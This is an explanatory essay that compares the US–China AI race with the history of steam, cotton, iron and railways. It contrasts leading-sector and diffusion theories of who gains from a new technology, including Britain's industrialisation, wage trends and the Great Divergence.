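# The US–China AI Race and the History of Industrial Revolutions and Railroads: Who Gains from a New Technology

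## What is being compared, and what it means to gain from a technology

The United States and China lead the world in building frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Politicians, economists and historians who argue about this rivalry often look for guidance in the history of steam, machine tools, electricity, railroads and computers. Some conclude from that history that the leading country collects most of the gains, while others conclude that an early lead guarantees little. Part of their disagreement is about the past itself, but much of it comes from different ideas of what counts as a lead and who has to end up richer for a country to have "won".

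### The claim that the leader wins

US President Donald Trump stated the first view most briefly on 13 September 2026, in Doonbeg, Ireland. A day earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Asked about slowing or regulating AI, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He also argued that winning would itself help with the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In a July interview with CNBC, he had called AI bigger than the internet and predicted that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned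 that the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead, as reported in June (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

The idea is older than the present administration, and it is not only American. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding collected earlier versions in his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021). He quotes Russian President Vladimir Putin, who said in 2017 that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and cites a report from the research organisation RAND with almost the same claim about fast-growing industries in general.

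The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more specific. In the extract reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the administration predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. (The government's web page for the *AI Action Plan* has "security" in place of "military".) This is a different claim from Trump's. An ecosystem presumably includes chips, data centres, software companies and users, so a country could have the best model in the world without having the largest ecosystem. The administration also likens the contest to the space race. That comparison seems a poor fit, since a Moon landing is a clear finish line and standards and economic benefits have no equivalent.

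Chinese President Xi Jinping has drawn on the same history for another purpose. In July 2018, at a summit in Johannesburg of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), Xi counted three past industrial revolutions: mechanisation in the 18th century, electricity in the 19th and the Information Age in the 20th. Xinhua's *Xi urges BRICS countries to deepen strategic partnership* (2018) gives the full text. Xi said a further revolution was under way, "greater in scope and depth", with big data and artificial intelligence among its frontier technologies. He spoke of countries whose interests were tied together, not of a race, and he proposed a partnership on the new industrial revolution and offered ten training programmes to help plan it. China wanted cooperation from the governments in the room, so the speech is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders think about the United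 States. But it does bring out an ambiguity in the word "gain". Trump and Bessent are talking about a country's rank, while Xi was talking about increasing countries' combined wealth, and a country can grow much richer from a new technology yet still fall in rank.

### Which technologies belong in the comparison

Most new technologies, even very useful ones, have no noticeable effect on a national economy. Those that do are mostly what economists call general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the concept its standard form in 1995, and Ding, drawing on their work and later research, lists three distinguishing features.

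The first is scope for continual improvement. An early version may be crude, but people can keep refining and adapting it for a long time. The second is pervasiveness, which means that a general-purpose technology has many different uses and that people in many industries use it. Screws meet only the second condition, because nearly every industry uses them but only to fasten objects together. The third is complementarity with other technologies. Most of the benefit comes from changing what surrounds the new technology, including other machines, the layout of workplaces and the training of staff, and comparatively little comes from swapping it in for whatever did the job before.

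Electricity passes all three tests, and the third is the most instructive. A steam-powered factory had one central engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. When owners first electrified, many replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved little energy. The large gains came once engineers gave each machine its own motor, because machines no longer had to stand along a shaft and managers could redesign the whole plant. Electrification on this scale also needed steam turbines, which let big utilities supply power from central stations. Ding dates the first dynamo practical for industry to the 1870s and the main boost to American manufacturing productivity to the 1920s, about five decades later. The boost came even later in other industrial countries.

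Ding uses electric vehicles as an example of an important technology that is not general-purpose. In a podcast interview, The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he argued that they have a single use, transportation, and offered a quick test: advances in AI will transform the making of electric vehicles, but advances in electric vehicles will not transform AI. This test shows which of the two is more enabling, but not how enabling a technology must be to qualify as general-purpose. The answer also depends on how the technology is defined. Batteries have uses beyond cars, so someone who counted batteries as the technology might reach a different verdict.

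The definition is therefore much easier to apply in hindsight. Ding admits this, recalling that 20 or 25 years ago many people expected nanotechnology to be the next great transformation. Ding gives three reasons for thinking AI fits the definition: its underlying methods are steadily improving, its uses are growing more varied, and inventors who cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of technical fields than those who cite biotechnology patents. The patent measure is useful because it doesn't require waiting for productivity statistics, but a citation is only a sign that somebody is building on an idea, and much more has to happen before an industry works differently.

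### Two theories of how a country gains

Scholars of international relations have mostly explained the link between technology and national power with leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by entering the fastest-growing new industries first and dominating them. The economist Walt Rostow drew up the classic sequence of these industries: cotton textiles, then railroads and iron, then steel, chemicals and electricity, then automobiles. Ding finds the theory's broad outline in the work of the historian Paul Kennedy and the political scientists Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson, though he grants that their accounts vary.

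Leading-sector theory closely follows the product cycle, a business model that the economist Raymond Vernon developed to explain trade. In Vernon's model, a firm introduces a new product and sells it at home, where it has no competition and can make a high profit. When the home market fills up, the firm exports. Foreign companies then learn to make the product themselves, and the extra profit disappears. Leading-sector theory applies this reasoning to countries. The pioneer earns monopoly profits only until others can imitate it, so its gains come early and don't last long. Modelski and Thompson describe an extreme kind of success, in which one economy "literally dominates the leading sector during its phase of high growth", but they also accept that the benefits spread more widely in the long run. So even under this theory a lead is temporary, and a country that wants to stay ahead has to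 find the next leading sector too.

Kennedy was concerned with the next step, in which differences in growth and technology shift the economic balance between countries, which then gradually affects the political and military balance. Ding quotes this account with approval, and it is compatible with more than one view of where growth comes from. Thompson supplied statistical evidence for the first step by matching output in leading sectors, such as civilian jet airframes, to the growth rates of the leading economies. Ding objects that such work shows a correlation but doesn't explain how one produces the other.

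Ding proposes an alternative, diffusion theory, first in the thesis and then in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In this theory, a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy better than its rivals do. Diffusion here includes both how many users adopt the technology and how intensively they use it. Ding argues that firms in advanced countries can copy or license one another's inventions fairly quickly, so no great power keeps a technology as broad as electricity to itself. The difference between serious rivals therefore has to come from how they use the technology.

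The two theories differ on which people matter most. If a monopoly on invention is decisive, a government should want outstanding scientists and well-funded laboratories, and the usual model is Germany's chemical industry before the First World War. Ding would count the chemical engineers instead, because they carry chemical processes into other industries. In his book, the people who matter most are "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors". He uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the schools, training and professional bodies that give many ordinary engineers the skills a general-purpose technology needs.

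| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When most of the gains come | Early, before rivals copy the new industry | Late, often decades after the first practical version |
| Where they arise | In a few new industries | Across many industries, old ones included |
| What puts a country ahead | A near-monopoly on innovation | Wider and better use |
| Institutions that matter most | Basic research and the training of top specialists | Education and training for a broad base of engineers |

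The two theories' lists of technologies overlap. Electricity is both a leading sector and a general-purpose technology. Cotton and automobiles are only leading sectors, and machine tools are only general-purpose, since they were never a large or new industry. Showing that a technology was important to a country's rise therefore does not show which theory is right. The timing of the gains and how widely they were spread can distinguish between the theories.

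The contrast is also less clear in practice than in a table. Ding concedes that invention can help diffusion, because countries whose firms led electrical innovation could more easily adopt electric power at scale, partly because engineers learned on the job in those firms. The version of leading-sector theory described here is also largely a critic's reconstruction from several authors who were not all answering the same question.

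Diffusion theory also has a narrow aim. Ding said in a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025) that his book examines how technology could have produced Britain's economic leadership, if technology was the driving force, and does not offer an overall explanation of why Britain became a great power. Other scholars object to the method, and their objection will be easier to judge after the cases. There is at least one good reason to test the older theory. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, that in the 1980s the US policy establishment feared Japan would overtake the United States by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors; Japan did not overtake it.

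### Who might gain

Both theories are about countries, and countries are only some of the possible winners. Arguments about AI slide between at least six:

- The inventing country, where the technology or its first commercial version originates. It gains what it earns before others catch up, and perhaps a lasting head start.
- The adopting country, which puts the technology to work. Its gain should show up in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from each combined unit of labour and capital.
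- The producing firms, which make and sell the technology. They gain profits, for as long as competitors let them.
- The investors who fund the infrastructure, such as track, power stations or data centres. They gain only if they earn more than the same money would have earned elsewhere.
- Workers, who gain through higher pay or better conditions, and who can lose their trade altogether.
- Customers, who get something better or cheaper than before. Much of this never appears in any company's accounts.

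Some of these gains come at the expense of others. If several companies build competing networks and prices collapse, customers benefit while investors lose money, and the country as a whole may still gain. A monopoly has the opposite effect, because its high price benefits shareholders but discourages use. It is therefore hard for a country to have both the monopoly profits that leading-sector theory emphasizes and the rapid spread that diffusion theory emphasizes.

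Gains can also cross borders, because shareholders and customers may live abroad. Developers of open-weight models, for example, publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the models. A company in one country can therefore do much of the inventing while users in another get much of the benefit. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, write that the United States and China lead in frontier models but will not necessarily become the largest economic beneficiaries.

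Keeping the six separate makes the assumptions behind a slogan easier to see. On its web page for the AI Action Plan, the US government goes from the size of an ecosystem to a golden age for the American people. That requires American firms to turn their position into profits or productivity, and workers and customers to then receive a share. Any of these steps might fail without the others failing. Sceptics can make the reverse mistake. Heavy losses for railway shareholders would not show that a country gained nothing from its railways, and a pioneering firm can go bankrupt in a country that goes on to lead.

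Each case below, starting with Britain, uses the same six headings. The comparison between the two kinds of country also depends on what is measured. Ding studies power transitions, in which one great power overtakes another as the leading economy, and judges them by productivity growth among countries large enough to compete. Ranking countries by income per person alone would put Switzerland above the United States today, and ranking them by total output alone would make China the most powerful country in the world during the first industrial revolution.

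## Britain, 1760–1840: the first country to industrialise

Britain is the best historical case for the claim that the pioneer takes the gains. Between about 1760 and 1840, British inventors and manufacturers mechanised cotton spinning, learned to make good iron cheaply and turned the steam engine from a mine pump into a source of power for factories. By the mid-nineteenth century Britain was the leading industrial economy, ahead of its European rivals and much further ahead of countries that had not industrialised. Few historians doubt any of this, but they disagree about how being first produced the lead and how long it took.

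### When Britain pulled ahead

In 1760 the Dutch had the highest income per person in the world, about 35 per cent above Britain's. Ding uses the Maddison Project, a database of historical national incomes, to date when Britain overtook the Netherlands. Britain first passed the Dutch in 1808, and by 1840 its income per person was about 10 per cent above theirs and 75 per cent above that of the French. The exact year is uncertain because the Dutch figures before 1807 cover only part of the country and there are none for 1809 to 1814.

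British manufacturing may have led earlier. The historian Paul Bairoch's widely used estimates of industrial output per head put Britain at 16 and France at 9 in 1800, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Ding discounts this gap because Bairoch left out construction and mining and allowed for an error of 25 to 30 per cent. But the gap only just fits within that error, so this is not a strong objection. Ding has better evidence in total factor productivity, which grew by about 0.3 per cent a year in Britain from 1780 to 1831 and by 0.75 per cent a year from 1831 to 1873. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021), reviews more recent research and also finds a gradual acceleration.

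Rostow, by contrast, placed Britain's take-off in the 1780s and 1790s, soon after the famous inventions, as leading-sector theory requires. If the main surge came after 1815, as Ding argues, its cause probably took decades to spread.

### Cotton and the export trade

The leading-sector account begins with cotton. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny (1764) and Richard Arkwright's water frame (1769) made spinning far more efficient, and British cotton output grew by 2,200 per cent between 1770 and 1815. British firms sold most of it abroad, and cotton's share of major exports rose from 1 per cent in 1750 to almost 40 per cent in 1801. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that English industrial history from 1787 to 1842 could be "almost resolved into the history of a single industry".

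However, exports were a small part of the economy. Ding cites an estimate that they made up 13 per cent of the demand for British industrial goods in 1770 and 16 per cent in 1841. Between 1800 and 1860 cotton accounted for 43 per cent of the growth in the value of exports but only 8 per cent of the growth in national income. The timing does not match either, because cotton's growth began to slow in the 1780s, while the growth of industry as a whole rose from 2 per cent a year to a peak of 3.8 per cent in the decade after 1815.

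These figures are strong evidence against the idea that monopoly profits from cotton exports made Britain the leading economy. Cotton was still important, though. Even after its growth slowed, the industry grew faster than the rest of British industry until 1860. The economist Deirdre McCloskey credited it with 15 per cent of all British productivity growth between 1780 and 1860, and Crafts once put the figure at 25 per cent.

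Makers of steam engines earned much less abroad. James Watt and Matthew Boulton held a patent until 1800, but their firm sold only 110 engines to foreign customers between 1775 and 1825. By then French and American manufacturers were making similar engines more cheaply. Of the roughly 946 steam engines at work in France in 1833, 759 were French-made.

### Cheap iron and the spread of machinery

Ding treats iron, and its use inside Britain, as central. In 1784 Henry Cort patented puddling, a process that made malleable iron cheap and plentiful. Iron's share of British manufacturing exports fell from 11 per cent in the mid-1790s to 2 per cent twenty years later, so its value cannot have come from foreign sales. Foundries learned to make tools for boring and cutting metal accurately, and workshops used those tools to build machinery for farming, printing, food processing and textiles. John Wilkinson's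 boring mill dates from 1774, but metalworking tools remained fairly crude until about 1815 and improved quickly over the following two decades.

In 1786, two French travellers, F. and A. de la Rochefoucauld-Liancourt, admired British machines for their cast-iron driving wheels and called ironworking the trade "in which we are most deficient". Yet by some estimates France made about twice as much iron as Britain at the time.

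Ding uses several kinds of record to show that the gains were broad. In a reconstruction of 17 industries in the 1841 economy, metal manufacture and metal goods had the strongest buying and selling links with the others. The textile industry took out 15 per cent of British patents between 1711 and 1850, more than any other, but almost half of all patents involved mechanical technology. The economic historian Peter Temin found that exports of goods such as carriages, glass, hardware and weapons kept pace with cotton exports through the first half of the nineteenth century. If only textiles and iron had improved, Britain should have become less competitive in other goods and started to import them.

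Economic historians disagree about whether growth was so broad. McCloskey attributed 56 per cent of productivity growth from 1780 to 1860 to farming and other activities outside the modernised industries, while Crafts's 1985 estimate was 27 per cent. Crafts lowered the estimate of total growth but kept McCloskey's figures for the modernised industries, which automatically shrank the remainder. He later conceded that the remainder might have been larger, but *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) still describes technological progress as very uneven. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of British workers. Ding's claim that growth was spread across many industries seems less settled than his claims that it came late and through wider use of technology.

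Machinery is also hard to separate from cotton. Manchester became the world centre of machine-tool development in the 1820s because its engineers had to shape so many cast-iron parts for textile mills. Cotton firms were paying for some of the skills and tools that later spread to other trades, so an advocate of leading-sector theory could fairly give cotton part of the credit.

### What steam added

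Steam is the technology people most associate with this period, and a standard example of a general-purpose technology. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured its contribution using growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. Crafts attributes two of these sources to steam.

One source of growth is additional equipment. Crafts measures its contribution by multiplying the growth in steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that steam engines earned for their owners. From 1850 to 1870, horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year and the income share was 1.2 per cent, so additional equipment added about 0.06 percentage points a year to growth.

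The other is cheaper power. In 1900 prices, one steam horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the saving by the 9.66 million horsepower in place by the end of the period gives about £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of national output. Over forty years, that comes to about 0.05 percentage points a year. Crafts made equivalent calculations for railways, which at first depended entirely on steam. The table gives the results as percentage points of annual growth in output per worker.

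| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing before 1830 and had its greatest effect in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly a hundred years after Watt's patent of 1769. Crafts reached the same conclusion in the journal version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004). The figures he later quoted from it are slightly higher after 1850 (0.41 and 0.31) and the same before 1830. Output per worker grew by about 0.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, so steam accounted for roughly a fifteenth of an already slow rate.

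Steam power spread slowly mainly because of its cost. A steam horsepower in a Lancashire cotton mill cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Watt's low-pressure engine burned about 12.5 pounds of coal to do the work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century did with 5, but high pressure required much better boilers, and textile mills did not have suitable ones until the 1840s. Water wheels remained good value, and steam did not catch up with water until 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower.

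Growth accounting leaves out any benefit that steam brought to other industries without its owners being paid for it. It also cannot show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else. Crafts argues that the uncounted benefits were small before 1850, since inventors had designed all the major textile machines for other forms of power. The benefits were probably larger afterwards, when better engines made it easier to concentrate industry in big towns. Including them would make steam's contribution before 1850 look even smaller compared with its later contribution.

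This result is a problem for anyone who attributes Britain's rise to its invention of the steam engine. It also limits what diffusion theorists can claim. Steam followed the slow path their theory describes, but most of its effect came after Britain had taken the lead, so Ding relies on iron machinery instead.

### Where the mechanics came from

French engineers could read about British machines, and France was itself the world's leading scientific country from the late eighteenth century until the 1830s. The Jacquard loom and the first continuous paper-making machine were both French inventions. People at the time joked that a perfect product had to be "invented in France and worked out in England". Britain did produce more of the major inventions, including 44 per cent of those on one list for 1811 to 1849, though such lists depend heavily on what their compilers count as major.

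Ding thinks France had too few people who could install, repair and improve machinery. The École Polytechnique, founded in 1794, gave a small elite the best technical education in the world, but until the mid-1830s only a third of its graduates went into private business. England had just two universities until 1826, and they contributed little. Of 498 British applied scientists and engineers born between 1700 and 1850, 329 had not been to university. Mechanics' institutes in Britain taught technical subjects to working people. By 1850 there were about 700, within a wider network of 1,020 technical associations with some 200,000 members.

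The institutes are not a complete answer, because most of them date from the 1820s or later, too late to have trained the people who built textile machinery in the 1790s. Apprenticeship fits the dates better. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) tested its importance by comparing the 41 counties of England to explain why textiles employed a much larger share of men in some counties than in others in 1831. To measure skills in the earlier period, they counted mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 and over in the 1851 census by county of birth, since most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s.

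Skills, low wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained 70 per cent of the variation in the textile share between counties. Counties with a 1 per cent larger share of skilled workers had, on average, a textile share about 2 per cent larger. Literacy, local banks and nearness to coal had no predictive power. Skilled mechanics might have moved to places that already had textile mills, so Kelly and colleagues repeated the test using the price of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century to predict where the skills would be. The result hardly changed. Skills and low wages explained little about where trades with unchanging technology, such as shoemaking, were located.

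This is good independent support for Ding's emphasis on ordinary engineers. It does not support the case for iron over cotton, because the industry that mechanics made possible in these counties was textiles, which includes cotton. The comparison with France is weaker than the one between counties. Some historians point out that France also had middle-level technical schools, whose graduates made up about 40 per cent of its trained engineers and technicians by the 1860s. Ding also leaves aside how much Britain owed to population growth, colonies, slavery or trade.

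### The attempt to keep machines and mechanics at home

Britain tried to preserve its lead by law. Parliament began restricting the export of textile equipment in 1695, and in the 1780s it extended the restrictions to equipment for metalworking and for making paper, glass and pottery. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate, and in 1799 Parliament made it an offence to entice coal miners abroad.

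Smugglers took machines out in pieces, and artisans left in large numbers, some of them for countries at war with Britain. Samuel Mearbeck, who had emigrated with a set of cutlery tools, wrote to his mother from Boston in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he left England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line from the satirical poem *Hudibras* that blames an oath on whoever demands it, and the officers laughed and wrote it down. The historian David Jeremy studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the restrictions, and concluded in *Damming the Flood* (1977) that they became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce.

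The government eventually gave up its bans. According to Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization*, a textbook chapter, emigration became legal in 1825 and the export of textile machinery in 1843. Between those years, the Board of Trade considered applications to export particular machines.

The bans may have slowed foreign competitors a little, but copying was difficult for other reasons. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, an essay from a European network of industrial heritage sites, lists several. Spies often could not speak the language or understand what they saw. Skilled workers who moved abroad found different raw materials and could not get the tools they were used to. In large-scale ironworking and machine-building, foreigners almost always needed a British artisan or engineer to bring the know-how. The government was therefore right to think its mechanics were valuable, but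 it could not keep them at home. More British artisans went to France after 1815, even as Britain pulled further ahead.

### Who in Britain gained

The firms that pioneered cotton spinning did not keep most of the benefit. Their business records suggest that in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries they earned 9 to 13 per cent on capital after depreciation, about normal for British business. Competition lowered prices, and many of the customers who gained were foreign, since British firms sold most of their cotton abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by 44 per cent.

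According to *Engels' pause* (2009), by the economic historian Robert Allen, owners of capital as a whole did better than workers in this period. Output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. The rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth century. Allen named the pause in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

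Allen's explanation is that Britain was short of capital. The country needed money for new machinery and for housing and streets in its growing towns, and in most trades employers could not simply use more labour instead. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money had to come from capitalists, who saved about a fifth of their income, and landowners, who saved somewhat less. Until profits had grown enough to finance the investment, owners of capital could charge a high price for it. Investment rose from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s, and eventually there was enough capital for wages to rise with productivity.

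Allen built this reasoning into a mathematical model that reproduces the timing of the pause fairly well. When he removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared, because there were fewer new workers to equip and house. But population growth alone can't be the cause, since the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising.

Other historians dispute the figures. Crafts recalculated the growth of output per worker with Allen's method and got 39 per cent, not 46. Allen's 12 per cent comes from Charles Feinstein's wage series, one of several. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used payments to workers hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year day-labourers worked. They found that the older series understate incomes in this period. Gregory Clark's series rises fastest.

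| Measure | Increase, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's wage series shows no lag over the period as a whole, and he concludes that workers were the main winners. Allen replies that wage growth pauses in Clark's series too, though less severely, and that Clark's national income figure for 1801 is well above estimates made at the time. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer either of the more optimistic series.

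Crafts's main objection holds even with Feinstein's pay figures. Comparing workers' pay with the prices of what they bought shows how well they lived, but measuring their share of national income requires comparing it with the prices of what the country produced. These two sets of prices diverged as manufactured exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper. On the second comparison, labour's share was 61 per cent of national income in 1770, 56 per cent in 1800 and 59 per cent in 1840. The share of profits rose from 17 to 28 per cent, but mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 to 12.5 per cent. Allen's model assumes that labour's share fell substantially between 1770 and 1860, so it is much weaker if Crafts is right.

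Crafts wrote partly in response to economists who cite Engels' pause as a warning about AI. He thinks the period is a poor precedent for rapid automation because productivity grew so slowly, but he agrees that living standards lagged. By his figures, output per worker rose 44 per cent between 1770 and 1840, while the purchasing power of pay rose 27 per cent. He considers even this a good result, because the population was growing about three times as fast as before, and earlier experience suggested that such growth would cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820.

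National averages also combine groups whose wages moved in opposite directions. Kelly and colleagues found that real wages rose sharply in the industrial north of England and collapsed in the previously prosperous south. Handloom weavers gained from mechanisation at first, because spinning machines gave them plenty of cheap yarn, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms replaced them. By 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence, and their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

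Britain gained from industrialising first, but slowly. Its income per person passed the Dutch level nearly forty years after Arkwright's and Watt's patents, and its productivity growth clearly sped up after about sixty. The average worker's pay began to keep pace with output only in the 1840s, after most of the first cotton mill workers had died.

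## The countries left behind, and the White House forecast of a second Great Divergence

Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands was small compared with the gap that opened between the industrial countries and most of Asia. Historians call this gap the Great Divergence, a name Kenneth Pomeranz popularized in a 2000 book. In January 2026, White House economists asked whether AI would cause a second Great Divergence. Whether the comparison works depends mostly on what caused the first one and on which countries pulled ahead and which fell behind.

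### How large the gap was, and when it opened

Most long-run comparisons of income draw on the work of the economist Angus Maddison, who used 1990 "international dollars" to allow for differences in prices between countries. By Maddison's estimates, British income per person rose from about $1,700 in 1820 to $4,900 in 1913. India's rose from about $530 to $670 over the same years, and China's fell from $600 to $550. The average Briton's income was about three times the average Chinese person's in 1820 and about nine times in 1913.

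The gap between rich and poor countries kept growing after that. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) compares 17 "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world. Average income in the Western group was 1.9 times that of the others in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. The richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times in 1950, according to *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014). These gaps came from small differences in yearly growth that lasted for generations. Income in the median Western country grew by 1.61 per cent a year between 1820 and 2000, against 0.86 per cent elsewhere.

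Britain was already well ahead of China in 1820, but historians disagree about when it pulled ahead. Maddison thought western Europe was ahead by 1500 at the latest. Pomeranz argued that the Yangzi delta, the rich region around present-day Shanghai, kept level with the richest parts of Europe until about 1800. Part of the dispute is about which areas to compare. China had 160 million people in 1600 and Great Britain had 4.2 million, so an average for China combines rich and poor regions on a much larger scale than an average for Britain.

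In *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, the economic historian Broadberry reviews newer estimates built from tax, farm and trade records and, comparing regions of similar size, dates the split to around 1700. By the 1820s, income per person in the Yangzi delta was about half the Dutch level. Pomeranz has since accepted an eighteenth-century date. The figures for the delta before the 1820s are less secure, because they assume the leading Chinese region was always about 75 per cent richer than China as a whole.

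If the date of 1700 is roughly right, Europe's leading region moved ahead of China's before anyone had mechanised cotton spinning or built an efficient steam engine. Industrial technology then made the gap much larger.

### Why Europe and not China

In 1969 the British sinologist Joseph Needham asked why the industrial revolution happened in Europe, even though China had led the world in technology until the fifteenth century. This became known as the Needham question, and people have been proposing answers ever since.

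Pomeranz attributed Britain's lead to coal and colonies. In the eighteenth century, England and the Yangzi delta were both crowded, commercial places that were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain could replace firewood with coal, which lay close to its manufacturers, while China's main deposits were in the north-west, far from the delta. Enslaved people in the Americas also grew cotton and sugar for Britain that would otherwise have taken up a great deal of European farmland. In his account, Britain escaped the land shortage more because of geography and conquest than because of better markets or cleverer inventors.

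If the divergence began as early as 1700, coal and colonies are harder to accept as a full explanation. American cotton became important to British mills only towards the end of the eighteenth century, so it can't have opened the gap. Steam engines added almost nothing to British growth before 1830, although coal also heated homes and was used to make iron. Coal and colonies seem to explain why the gap kept widening better than why it appeared.

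Broadberry's own account starts from the fact that British growth was slow. Income per person rose by 0.82 per cent a year in the second half of the seventeenth century but by only 0.19 per cent a year in the first half of the eighteenth. Broadberry argues that Britain and the Netherlands stood out because they stopped losing what they had gained. Elsewhere in Europe and Asia, long declines followed periods of growth. Incomes in Britain and the Netherlands rose after the Black Death of 1348 and stayed up when the population recovered, while China became poorer as its population expanded under the Qing dynasty. This account fits the dates better than Pomeranz's, but it doesn't explain why the two economies stopped shrinking, so it is partly a more accurate description of the puzzle.

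Writers in Hong Kong have recently reversed the Needham question. In *The AI industrial revolution*, a South China Morning Post article, Chow (2026) reports on a guest lecture given in June by Erik Baark, a professor emeritus at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Baark asked why China is "now able to contribute to global science and innovation", and why Chinese innovation even seems to have a dynamism of its own. Chow contrasts this with decades of Western claims that China could only copy foreign technology or rely on subsidies.

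This history also matters politically in mainland China. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes a mural at a Beijing subway station that opened in 1984. The mural celebrates paper, movable type, the compass and gunpowder, and was installed when Deng Xiaoping was making science and technology the main means of modernising the country. Bequelin argues that China's approach to AI owes much to the part science played in rescuing the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse.

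Both versions of the Needham question are about who invents. All four inventions in the mural spread to Europe, and centuries of technological leadership did not stop China from falling behind. So neither a revival of Chinese invention nor an American lead settles who will gain from AI.

### Technologies arrive sooner, but poor countries use them less

A country can miss out on a technology by getting it late or by making little use of it. Comin and Mestieri measured the delay and the extent of use separately for 25 technologies, from cotton spindles to the internet, in 139 countries.

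Comin and Mestieri began with the amount of each technology in use over time relative to the size of the economy, such as the number of telephone lines compared with GDP. The resulting curves have much the same shape everywhere, rising steeply at first and then more slowly. If a country gets telephones later than others, its curve lies further to the right. If it uses fewer telephones at the same stage, its curve lies lower. They estimated the common shape mainly from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records. They then measured how far each of the other curves had shifted sideways, which gives the adoption lag, and vertically, which gives the intensity of use. About 65 per cent of the combinations of country and technology produced usable estimates.

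The average adoption lag was 130 years for spindles, which date from 1779, and 6 years for the internet. Lags shrank faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones. Comin (2016) points out that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within very few years.

The gap in how intensively countries used new technologies, by contrast, widened. Non-Western countries used spindles and steamships almost as intensively as Western countries did, but their relative use of a technology was about 0.5 per cent lower for each year later it was invented, or about 40 per cent lower for one invented a century later. However, the date of invention accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries.

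Comin and Mestieri then put both trends into a model in which new technologies raise a country's productivity only as the country adopts them. The income gap in the model grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, about 75 per cent of the actual increase. (The often-quoted figure of 80 per cent comes from their 2013 draft.) Late adoption accounts for half of the model's nineteenth-century divergence. In the twentieth century, adoption lags were shrinking, and the widening gap in intensity accounts for the continued divergence. If the gap in intensity had stayed as it was before industrialisation, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

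This is good evidence for the part of diffusion theory about intensity of use, but it doesn't show why poor countries use technologies less. The measure of intensity combines the effects of everything that holds a technology back in a particular country, such as bad roads, scarce credit or powerful opponents, and Comin and Mestieri deliberately take no position on which matters most.

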